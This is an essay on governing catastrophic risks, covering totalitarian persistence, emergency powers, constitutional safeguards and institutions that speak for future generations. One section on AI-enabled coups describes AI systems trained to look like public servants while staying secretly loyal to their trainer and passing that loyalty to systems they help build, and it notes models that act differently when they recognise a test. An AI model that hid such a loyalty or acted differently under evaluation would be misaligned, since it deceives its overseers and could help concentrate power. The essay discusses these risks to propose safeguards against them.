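An inspector who can close a laboratory to prevent a pandemic could also close one because it belongs to a political opponent. The worst result of such abuse would be a permanent tyranny.

### How past totalitarian regimes ended

Totalitarian governments try to remake how people think and behave, and in the twentieth century they killed more than 100 million civilians. The main ones didn't last very long, but the economist Bryan Caplan thinks they could have lasted much longer ("The totalitarian threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008). If he is right, totalitarianism may be more than a temporary danger.

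Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their regimes were very secure even while millions of people starved. The regimes relaxed control later, when conditions were better, because new leaders no longer wanted to rule that way. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping largely returned Chinese farming to private hands, and Gorbachev began reforms that grew until the Soviet Union broke up.

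Caplan argues that these leaders changed course largely because freer countries existed. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this by cutting off contact with the outside world, but then it stops learning from other countries and may become too weak to defend itself.

Officials of a totalitarian world government would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Longer lives would also remove the chance that a regime ends when its leader dies. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. He expects better surveillance to matter less, because after Stalin's death the Soviet government kept the public in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to such regimes came from secret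 sceptics inside the ruling party. Cameras would do little to expose them, but brain scans or genetic tests might.

Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 percent if that number falls to one. These figures imply that he gives a single world state at most a 20 percent chance.

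They are one person's guesses from very few cases, as he acknowledges, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one case. North Korea also suggests that totalitarian rule can survive next to a free country for longer than his argument implies. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, with a far richer South Korea across the border.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present system. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start as a democracy, but if it decayed, no free country would remain outside it. He would rather keep many competing governments. He wouldn't ban research on genetics or life extension, because people would benefit enormously from it, but he wants heavy scrutiny of how governments use it.

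### When a ruler needs fewer people

Caplan thought it highly implausible that the first country to make an AI breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to take over the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how a small group might use AI to seize power within one country.

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to obey. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but many of them held back. The 190 members who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it a few hours later.

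Suppose each participant in a plot has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 percent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him. Someone at an AI company could train a system to appear to serve the public while secretly being loyal to its trainer, and that system might pass the loyalty on to other systems it helped build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

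Under one proposal for preventing AI-assisted coups, developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, have them audited for secret loyalties, and protect them from tampering. Developers would also share advanced capabilities with several independent groups. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directed too much of it. They would avoid merging all advanced AI development into one national project unless other dangers required it.

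No AI system today can replace an army, so this is a forecast. Finke estimates that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which supports Caplan's doubt that one country could keep a large lead. But even a lead that short could let whoever controls the models act before their own country's parliament and courts can respond.

The safeguards have problems too. Some models already behave differently when they seem to recognise a test, which would make a secret loyalty hard to find. Sharing advanced AI widely, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose, would also give access to more people who might use it to make a virus. Giving a legislature and a court their own access to such a system would be safer than releasing it to everyone.

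*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a separate centre of power, with checks and balances among these systems, the public, the state and companies. The plan assumes a liberal democracy, so a country would need to adopt it before anyone tried to seize power.

### When is a protective authority worth the danger?

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the world faces a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each decade. A new authority with strong powers would cut this to 1 percent, but would add a 0.5 percent chance per decade that somebody used those powers to establish a permanent tyranny. If C is how bad the catastrophe would be and T is how bad the tyranny would be, the authority is worth having when

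0.01 × C > 0.005 × T

In other words, it is worth having only if the tyranny would be less than twice as bad as the catastrophe.

The answer depends on whether people could recover from a catastrophe or a tyranny. Suppose losing the whole future, through extinction or permanent tyranny, counts as a loss of 100, a catastrophe from which humanity recovers counts as 10, and a tyranny that eventually falls counts as 20. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of recovering from a catastrophe, the expected loss from one is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. If the authority's design gives any tyranny an 80 percent chance of falling, the expected loss from one is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36.

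| Catastrophe | Tyranny | Expected loss avoided per decade | Expected loss added per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always extinction | Always permanent | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% chance of recovery | Always permanent | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 90% chance of recovery | 80% chance of falling | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Always extinction | 80% chance of falling | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The authority is clearly worth having if it prevents extinction. If it prevents a disaster that humanity would probably survive, it does more harm than good unless people can end a tyranny. Making a tyranny easier to end reduces the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.18, as much as making one nearly two-thirds less likely would.

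Some people would put the loss from a permanent tyranny above 100. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Anyone who put the loss at 250 would reject the authority even in the first row.

The table also leaves out the effect of tyranny on other dangers. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such states can move fast once their leaders take a danger seriously, as the Soviet Union did when Stalin wanted nuclear weapons.

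### Guard against the worst abuse, or weigh every risk?

In *The Constitution of Risk* (2013), the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule contrasts two ways of writing constitutional rules. Under precautionary constitutionalism, designers try above all to prevent the worst abuses, such as dictatorship. The philosopher David Hume expressed this view when he advised anyone designing a government to suppose that every man is a knave. Under optimizing constitutionalism, which Vermeule prefers, designers weigh all political risks, including the risk that a government will be too weak to protect people, and give none automatic priority. They accept some abuse as an unavoidable result of giving officials useful powers. For example, a police force that could never arrest an innocent person would catch very few murderers.

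Vermeule argues in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that strict rules often give way just when people need them. In a crisis, judges know little about the threat and are afraid to block the government, so they tend to interpret whatever law is available as permitting its actions.

Protecting against one danger can increase another. In the 1780s, opponents of the proposed US constitution wanted to ban a peacetime army because a ruler might use it against the people. Alexander Hamilton replied that without an army the country would be open to invaders, who would destroy its liberty just as surely.

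Precautions against abuse of power can cause the abuse they are supposed to prevent. If checks and balances block urgent reforms, the public may welcome a dictator who promises to remove them. The evidence for this comes mainly from Latin America. Vermeule acknowledges that it is disputed, because already unstable countries may have been more likely to choose presidential systems. He adds that courts can often deal with abuses after they happen, so it may be unnecessary to forbid a power in advance.

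In *A Fox in the Hedges* (2015), a review of Vermeule's book, the law professor Jonathan Turley objects that Vermeule neither defines the risks clearly nor explains how much weight to give each one. A remote possibility, such as checks and balances leading to dictatorship, can then count as much as a common danger, such as officials abusing their power. Turley also thinks something is lost when rights become risks to balance, because the framers of the Bill of Rights wanted to protect free speech as something good in itself.

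Harvard Law School quotes Vermeule as saying that government never allows "scientific precision". He suggests asking people with sound judgment for their views and more or less averaging them. This is reasonable for many decisions, but in a crisis the people averaging the views may be the ones who want the power.

Of Turley's objections, the most important for catastrophic risk is that a constitution is hardly optimal if it lets one branch of government take over and destroy the constitutional system. Vermeule could answer that a catastrophe might destroy that system too, so refusing the government a power isn't automatically the cautious choice. But his argument for dealing with abuses afterwards fails if the abuse is irreversible, because a court can't correct a government that has abolished it.

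The better approach therefore depends on whether somebody could undo the abuse. If health officials wrongly close a laboratory, a court can reopen it and award compensation, so lawmakers can weigh the costs and benefits of giving officials that power. Strict rules make more sense for powers that could disable the courts, the legislature or elections, though even there a complete ban can be too rigid. Ukraine had good reason to postpone elections after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but its parliament had to keep renewing martial law, usually for 90 days at a time. Vermeule accepts that weighing all the risks may lead to strict precautions in particular areas, so both approaches can support strict rules for the most dangerous powers.

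### How the safeguards work

A narrow mandate limits a power to stated purposes, which helps courts and officials recognise unlawful orders. The mandate needs to be in law. In 2020 Singapore's government said it would use data from its Covid-19 tracing app only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data under existing law and had already used it in a murder investigation. Parliament then limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime.

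If a separate body declares the emergency, a leader cannot give himself extra powers. In the Roman Republic, a consul named a dictator, normally someone other than himself, for no more than six months. The arrangement worked for about three centuries, until Sulla and then Caesar used their armies to take the office without the time limit. Germany's 1919 constitution let the president both declare an emergency and rule by decree. Parliament could cancel his decrees, but he could dissolve parliament. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended free speech and protection from arbitrary arrest until 1945.

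The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that emergency powers should need more and more support to continue. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for about two months. Further two-month extensions would need 60 percent, then 70 percent, then 80 percent from then on. After roughly half a year, a little over 20 percent of either house could therefore end the emergency by voting against an extension.

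American law works almost the opposite way. The president can renew a national emergency every year, and if he vetoes a resolution to end it, Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House of Representatives failed to override the veto.

Vermeule objects that Ackerman's rule might make lawmakers grant emergency powers more freely, because they would know a harder vote was coming soon. That could happen, but several short emergencies are usually less dangerous than one that never ends. Dangers that don't end are a bigger problem for the rule. If anyone could make a deadly virus at home, a minority of lawmakers could end a protection that people still needed. Ackerman's rule therefore suits temporary powers better than a permanent system like the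 surveillance Bostrom describes.

Governments can also avoid such rules by using a different law. South Africa's constitution requires a 60 percent vote in the National Assembly to extend a state of emergency a second time. During the pandemic the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law. That law let a minister extend the state of disaster month by month, and it lasted just over two years.

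An expiry date ends a power automatically, so a government that wants to keep it has to win a new vote. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers lapsed on schedule in March 2022. But ministers had imposed most of the lockdown rules under a public health law from 1984, which had no such limit.

Courts can stop a government only if judges are willing to rule against it and officials obey. In 2015, France's highest administrative court upheld the house arrest of environmental activists under emergency powers introduced after terrorist attacks, which fits Vermeule's doubts. Israel's Supreme Court was less deferential. In April 2020 it ruled that the security service couldn't keep tracking the phones of people with Covid-19 unless parliament passed a law allowing it. Parliament passed one, and the next year the court limited the tracking mainly to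 people who didn't cooperate with contact tracers.

If the keys to a system are divided, several people have to agree before anyone can use it. Suppose five people hold keys, any three can switch the system on, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. The chance that enough of them are corrupt to misuse the system is about 0.9 percent. If all five have to agree, that chance falls to 1 in 100,000. But if each also has an independent 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, requiring all five leaves a 41 percent chance that nobody can use the system in time, compared with 0.9 percent when three are enough. These figures assume that the keyholders are independent, which they won't be if one president appoints and can dismiss them all.

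Whistleblower protection makes people more likely to expose abuses. If a plot needs ten people, raising the chance that each will expose it from 1 to 5 percent lowers the chance that it stays secret from 90 to 60 percent. A California law passed in 2025 forbids large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. Such laws work only if somebody outside the organisation can act on the report. They will achieve less if AI reduces the number of people who know about a plot.

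### What governments have done with emergency powers

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. In 2022, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied whether these provisions help governments cope with natural disasters. They found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. Human rights also suffered more in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt hadn't expected the result on deaths, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as an excuse to increase their power.

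The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline during a state of emergency than without one. Neither study proves that emergency powers cause the harm. Governments declare emergencies when something is already going wrong, and a war or a violent uprising can damage a democracy whatever powers its leaders have. But the results don't support the idea that stronger emergency powers generally keep people safer.

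Hungary shows how one emergency can lead to another. In March 2020 its parliament let the government rule by decree without an end date. Parliament withdrew that power in June, but the government declared a new pandemic emergency in November. In May 2022, as that emergency was about to end, the government declared another because of the war in Ukraine, and it was still extending this one in 2025.

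France's state of emergency ended, but many of its powers survived. The government declared it on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. In July 2016, days after an attack in Nice, the National Assembly approved an extension by 489 votes to 26. That 95 percent majority would have met even Ackerman's highest threshold. When the emergency ended in November 2017, a new law temporarily kept milder versions of several of its powers. Parliament made them permanent in 2021.

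The United States did something similar after the attacks of September 2001. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The National Security Agency used one of the other two to collect phone records in bulk. Congress extended that provision several times, but after Snowden's disclosures it let the provision lapse for a day in June 2015 and then restored it without bulk collection.

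## Who should decide, and who speaks for future people?

Courts and expiry dates can limit a dangerous power, but somebody has to decide which dangers justify it and how much freedom to give up for protection. In a democracy, voters ultimately decide, at least in principle. But many of the people with the most to lose from an existential catastrophe can't vote because they haven't been born. Barrett and Schmidt point out in *Longtermist political philosophy* that future people, unlike most other groups, cannot advocate for their own interests.

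### Is existential risk a reason for less democracy or more?

Porter and Gibbons argue that existential risk is a reason to stop treating democracy as a requirement of justice. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp argue that it is a reason to give the public more say in research on these risks and in the policies based on it. The table compares their arguments step by step.

| | Porter and Gibbons | Cremer and Kemp |
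|---|---|---|
| What people need | Every generation needs earlier ones to have kept existential risk low | People need a say in which risks to take, because the answer depends on their values |
| Who falls short now | Voters who know little and reason badly, and politicians who look only to the next election | A small group of researchers and funders with unusual moral views |
| Who might do better | Some liberal system without equal votes, perhaps one nobody has tried | A larger and more varied group that discusses the question before voting |
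| What follows | Justice should permit experiments with such systems | Policies against existential risk should need the approval of ordinary citizens |

Porter and Gibbons would permit only systems that protect freedom of conscience and the other basic liberties, and in which any political inequality benefits everyone, including the people with less power. They would not allow an ordinary dictatorship. One candidate is epistocracy, which gives more political power to people who know more. Another is lottocracy, which chooses lawmakers by lot, as many countries choose jurors.

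Porter and Gibbons compare choosing a political system to having to bet on a horse race before seeing all the horses. A bettor who sees one horse hobble past with three legs in casts can't be sure that the others are healthier, but he has reason to doubt that the injured horse will win every race. They think voter ignorance, irrationality and short-termism are similar reasons to doubt that democracy always keeps existential risk lowest, even though nobody has tried most of the alternatives.

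The comparison leaves out how dangerous the experiment could be. Someone who loses a bet can choose a different horse next time, but citizens who give up their votes may have no election in which to get them back. It would also be hard to tell which system was best at preventing extinction. Porter and Gibbons don't say how large the experiments should be, but a temporary trial in one city or one chamber of a parliament would be much safer than changing a whole country's constitution.

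Cremer and Kemp begin with the problem that defining an existential catastrophe requires deciding which futures are worth having. In 2013 Bostrom defined existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature people could achieve. By that definition, a fair and peaceful society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. Cremer and Kemp doubt many people would agree.

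Ord leaves humanity's potential undefined. He wants people to make the world safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't postpone the whole question, because they need to know which futures to avoid before they can guard against them. This is a good objection for a future without further technology or one under constant surveillance. It matters much less for extinction, which Cremer and Kemp accept most people would want to prevent.

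Cremer and Kemp also object to who is making these judgements. The main research centres are mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide much of the money. They trace the field's most influential work to three beliefs: that it would be valuable for people to use technology to become more than human, that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, and that effects on the far future should often determine what people do now. In one survey, only 23.6 percent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, a broader view than the belief about total wellbeing. In a 2007 survey of an association for people who want to enhance human beings, 90 percent of respondents were men.

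Neither survey covered people who study existential risk, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that a rare view can still be correct. Some researchers now also want to stop the development of dangerous technology, an option Cremer and Kemp said the field neglected. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

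Their stronger point is that advice that sounds technical can contain moral views that go unnoticed. *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest risk of the century, but recommends safety research rather than a halt to AI development. Someone who expected less good from advanced AI might prefer not to build it, given the same risk. Who is right depends partly on how much the benefits are worth, and AI experts have no special authority on that.

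### Do large groups decide well?

Both arguments depend on whether ordinary people, deciding together, would make good choices about these dangers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that they would under certain conditions. Suppose voters choose between two options, and each independently has a 51 percent chance of picking the better one. With 1,001 voters, the majority will be right about 74 percent of the time, and with 10,001, about 98 percent.

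However, if each voter has only a 49 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right 26 percent of the time with 1,001 voters and 2 percent of the time with 10,001. Porter and Gibbons think voters probably have a less than 50 percent chance of being right on many important questions, including existential risk. Real voters also influence each other, and the best policy often isn't on the ballot.

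Cremer and Kemp rely on research by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which found that a varied group of problem solvers can do better than a more uniform group whose members are individually better. Porter and Gibbons reply that this works only if the members of the varied group are competent enough. Neither side has tested whether voters are competent enough to judge the danger from an engineered virus.

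The record of existing governments is more favourable to democracy. Cremer and Kemp cite research finding that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. Porter and Gibbons suggest that this may be due to liberal institutions, such as free markets and protected rights, rather than equal votes. They also cite the political scientist Stefan Wurster, who found that any advantage democracies had on environmental problems was limited to those that are local or technically easy to solve. Most existential risks are neither local nor technically easy to solve.

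Still, the alternatives in this comparison are mostly authoritarian states. Porter and Gibbons defend liberal systems without equal votes, and there are hardly any of those to study. They are right that this leaves the question open, but it also means they have no successful example to cite.

Cremer and Kemp's other reason for democracy is that the public can veto extreme measures. One low estimate of the number of people who could live in the future, if humanity stays on Earth, is 10¹⁶. If every possible life counts equally, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million would be worth as much as saving

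10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁹

or a billion lives. A planner who trusted this calculation might accept the deaths of almost a billion living people in return for a tiny reduction in risk. Voters almost certainly wouldn't, since they could be among the dead.

Existing governments often don't give voters that protection. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp see this as a warning about how governments respond to existential threats, because American leaders used the danger of sudden nuclear war to justify both this power and much greater military secrecy.

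But the public and its representatives don't always restrain a government. After the 2016 attack in Nice, the French National Assembly voted almost unanimously to extend emergency powers. A public veto is therefore likely to work better when a government is calculating coldly than when it is frightened. Voters can also be too cautious. Cremer and Kemp note that many people complain about public opposition to nuclear power, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

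The two sides agree more about small groups than about elections. Both see some promise in choosing citizens at random and giving them time to question experts. Porter and Gibbons suspect this would do more than most reforms to counter voter ignorance, but suggest a body that screened out especially ignorant or irrational people might do even better. However, whoever designs the screening could use it to exclude opponents. For decades, officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting.

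### Why governments put off distant problems

Political short-termism is the tendency of governments to choose benefits soon over larger ones later. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill divide its causes into lack of knowledge, lack of motivation, and institutional obstacles.

Some neglect of the future is reasonable, because nobody can predict the effects of a policy far ahead. But people also react more strongly to vivid dangers than to abstract trends, and they often assume the future will resemble the recent past. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, give the example of New Zealand, whose pandemic plans concentrated on influenza although experts had called coronaviruses a time bomb after the SARS outbreak. Before Covid-19, decision-makers hadn't considered closing the border and quarantining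 arrivals, which turned out to be the country's most effective measures.

Well-informed people may still care less about the future. Economists use the term pure time preference for valuing a benefit less simply because it comes later. Even a small preference has a large effect over centuries. At 1 percent a year, one death today counts as much as

1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145

deaths in 500 years. People also favour their families and communities, which consist almost entirely of people alive now.

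Elections make this worse. Suppose a flood barrier would cost each voter $100 now and save each of them $1,000 in 20 years. If elections were held every four years, the politicians who funded it would face five of them before anyone saw the benefit. Official estimates of what a law will cost often cover no more than a decade, so they might include the whole cost of the barrier and none of the savings.

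Voters may also doubt that later governments will keep the promise. If each of the next five governments had a 60 percent chance of continuing the project, the chance that all five did so would be 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. The expected saving would then be $78, so a voter who cares a great deal about the future could still reasonably refuse to pay $100. Binding later governments to the project would do more to persuade this voter than another report about floods.

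John and MacAskill add that round-the-clock news forces politicians to respond before they have time to think, and that companies with short horizons pressure the politicians who depend on them. Founders Pledge accepts a similar list of causes in its *Longtermist institutional reform report*, but is uncertain how much they contribute to short-termism and how much policy would improve without them.

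### Four ways to represent future people

John and MacAskill propose research offices, impact statements, citizens' assemblies and a new chamber of parliament. They think governments could introduce all but the new chamber right away.

A research office would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Professional associations, rather than politicians, could choose its researchers, and the legislature might have to respond to its reports. The US Congress had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. It produced 750 studies, and a 1990 study found that 91 percent of congressional staff considered its reports useful or very useful. According to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

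These figures suggest that the office was worth having, but not that it made Congress care more about the distant future. Saving money on fuel projects appeals even to politicians who think only about the next budget. A harder test is whether they would act on warnings about a pandemic that might come in 40 years.

A posterity impact statement would estimate how a proposed law would affect future people. Many governments already require similar statements about effects on the environment. Lord Bird introduced a bill in the British House of Lords that would have made public bodies look at least 25 years ahead and explain how they would reduce any harm, but the bill didn't become law. John and MacAskill would set no limit on how many years the statements cover, and would give future people's wellbeing the same weight as that of people alive today. Lawmakers who proposed something harmful might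 face only embarrassment, or they might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.

A futures assembly would be a permanent group of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lottery, who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a high salary and could call on experts. A larger assembly would be less likely to leave out small groups. If a minority makes up 2 percent of the population, an assembly of 50 would have about a 36 percent chance of including none of its members, while an assembly of 250 would have less than a 1 percent chance.

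Ireland created a temporary Citizens' Assembly of 100 people in 2016. Its work led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and it substantially shaped the government's Climate Action Plan. John and MacAskill also cite research in which discussion among randomly chosen citizens reduced polarisation. Cremer and Kemp report that climate assemblies have recommended far-reaching policies, including laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. They add that people often become more concerned and more willing to act after studying a subject together.

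These assemblies are good evidence that ordinary people can discuss difficult questions and that governments sometimes follow their advice. They are weaker evidence that an assembly would speak for people centuries away. Climate change already harms people alive today, so an assembly could support action on it without considering the distant future. People can also disagree about who counts as a future person. Opponents of abortion would say that the Irish assembly neglected people not yet born.

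An upper house for future generations would have much more power than an assembly, because no law could pass without its consent. Most of its members would be ordinary citizens and some would be experts, all chosen by lot. The house would set measurable long-term targets together with an independent research body, and its members' pensions would depend on the results decades later. In one version, the members serving then would decide how large a pension their predecessors deserved. John and MacAskill hope they would judge with the distant future in mind, because a later house would judge them too.

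This arrangement might reward the wrong people. If a regime made its own values permanent, later members who shared those values could give generous pensions to the people who had let it happen. If pensions depended instead on a measurable target, such as economic growth in 40 years, a member would gain nothing by protecting a language or a species that the target left out.

Other reformers would give young people more power, since they will live longer with the results. Parliaments could reserve seats for them, or their votes could count for more than older people's. Porter and Gibbons point out that both measures depart from political equality and so hardly count as a defence of it. They also doubt that any of these reforms would be enough. People can care about the future and still be badly informed about it, which might lead to what Porter and Gibbons call "ignorant and irrational long-termism".

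### Would these bodies serve future people?

The physicist Jess Riedel raised a more basic objection in 2020, that telling an assembly to represent future people doesn't give its members a reason to do so. Living voters can remove politicians who neglect them, but future people can't reward or punish anyone. Meanwhile, companies and campaign groups have strong reasons to win the members over to their own causes.

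John replied that nearly everyone already cares somewhat about future generations, and that members of an assembly chosen by lot would be free of the elections, party loyalties and fundraising that stop politicians from acting on that concern. This is plausible for dangers that also threaten people alive now. A 30-year-old member could easily live to see a pandemic in 2060, and so has a personal reason to want protection from it. But on nuclear waste that could poison someone in 5,000 years, members would have only their consciences to guide them. The guardians of the Whanganui River, by contrast, answer to living people who would notice if they neglected it.

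Opponents of a project could also use impact statements to delay it. In a comment on Riley Harris's summary of the proposals, one reader argued that American environmental reviews now harm the environment by delaying clean infrastructure. Riedel thought posterity statements could be worse, because people can often check an environmental forecast within a reasonable time, while nobody alive today can check a forecast for the year 2300.

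An independent research office could write the statements, which would make it harder for politicians to slant them. But that wouldn't make the forecasts more accurate, and even sincere forecasts can do great harm when they are wrong. In the twentieth century, many people expected a growing population to run out of resources. The critique *evaluation of longtermist institutional reform* argues that these predictions were wrong and helped inspire mass sterilisation and population control programmes in India and China. People who were vaguely optimistic about growing more food turned out to be right.

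A powerful body for future generations might have supported those programmes in good faith. John and MacAskill would guard against this with a strong constitution that protects the basic rights of both living and future people. Those protections would be especially important for an upper house, because it could block laws. A purely advisory assembly would do less damage if its forecasts were wrong, but it would be easier to ignore when they were right.

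### Can they survive a change of government?

Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill think these cases suggest that bodies with a veto or similar power are still too partisan to survive a change of government. They recommend starting with weaker bodies and building support for stronger ones.

Two cases are not much evidence, and Hungary's office lost its separate status under a new constitution that changed many other institutions too. Weak bodies don't always last either. The Office of Technology Assessment could only advise Congress, and Congress still closed it. Boyd and Wilson cite New Zealand's Public Health Advisory Committee, which had a legal mandate but became powerless under a government that didn't support it. The chief science adviser's reports on risk also stopped when his term ended and the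 government changed.

Governments have kept creating such bodies, and Founders Pledge counts new ones in Finland, Singapore and the United Kingdom among recent successes. John and MacAskill report that Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has influenced the civil service and made the country more receptive to warnings about improbable disasters. Such influence is a more useful measure of success than the number of new offices, because a government can create an office and then ignore it.

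Some institutions last for centuries. Founders Pledge mentions Iceland's parliament, dating from 930, and Al-Azhar University in Cairo, dating from 970. But few institutions survive that long, and people in every generation had their own reasons to keep these two. An office that asks the living to make sacrifices for people who don't yet exist will have fewer natural supporters. It may last longer if it also helps the living, such as by preparing for floods and pandemics.

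### What a national risk body would need

Boyd and Wilson describe a body that would protect present and future people. They looked for an arrangement that could prepare New Zealand for extreme risks such as engineered pandemics, nuclear winter and dangerous AI. Ordinary departments are busy with daily work, and each tends to think its own risks matter most.

They want the new body to be anticipatory, looking for dangers that have never happened. It should be central, so that it can compare all the risks and direct money to where it will do the most good, and it should coordinate departments and other groups whose work overlaps. It should be apolitical, transparent enough for outsiders to find its mistakes, and able to adapt as technology changes. It should also be accountable, with a named person responsible for the work. The table compares four of their options.

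| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Close to the people who make decisions | Secretive, and open to political use |
| Independent parliamentary commissioner | Free to give unwelcome advice | The government can ignore the advice |
| Parliamentary committee | Likely to last, and able to hold inquiries | Its members are politicians with elections to win |
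| Auditor-General | Already exists and reports to parliament | Extreme risk would be one job among many |

Boyd and Wilson prefer a commissioner who works with a parliamentary committee. This makes sense because each could offset a weakness in the other. The commissioner would not have to win elections, and the committee would give some politicians a reason to read the commissioner's reports. Boyd and Wilson also want the law to guarantee the body's funding and require it to report regularly. A later parliament could still change that law, but only in public.

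Publishing the risks would help too. When Boyd and Wilson wrote in 2021, New Zealand kept its national risk register secret. The United Kingdom's was public but incomplete. It covered nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, which could starve people in countries no bomb had hit, and it mentioned AI only once, in passing. Some details have to stay secret because they would show an attacker where a country is weak. Boyd and Wilson would remove those and publish the rest, so that a government would have to act on each danger or explain why it accepted it.

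A public register could also help citizens take part in the decision. Boyd and Wilson suggest surveys, citizens' juries and hui (Māori assemblies) to find out how much risk people will accept. Experts could then estimate how likely a disaster is and what a safeguard would do, while a citizens' jury considered whether the protection was worth the loss of privacy or freedom. Porter and Gibbons' worry about ignorant voters and Cremer and Kemp's worry about unrepresentative experts would remain, but each group would answer the questions it is better placed to answer.
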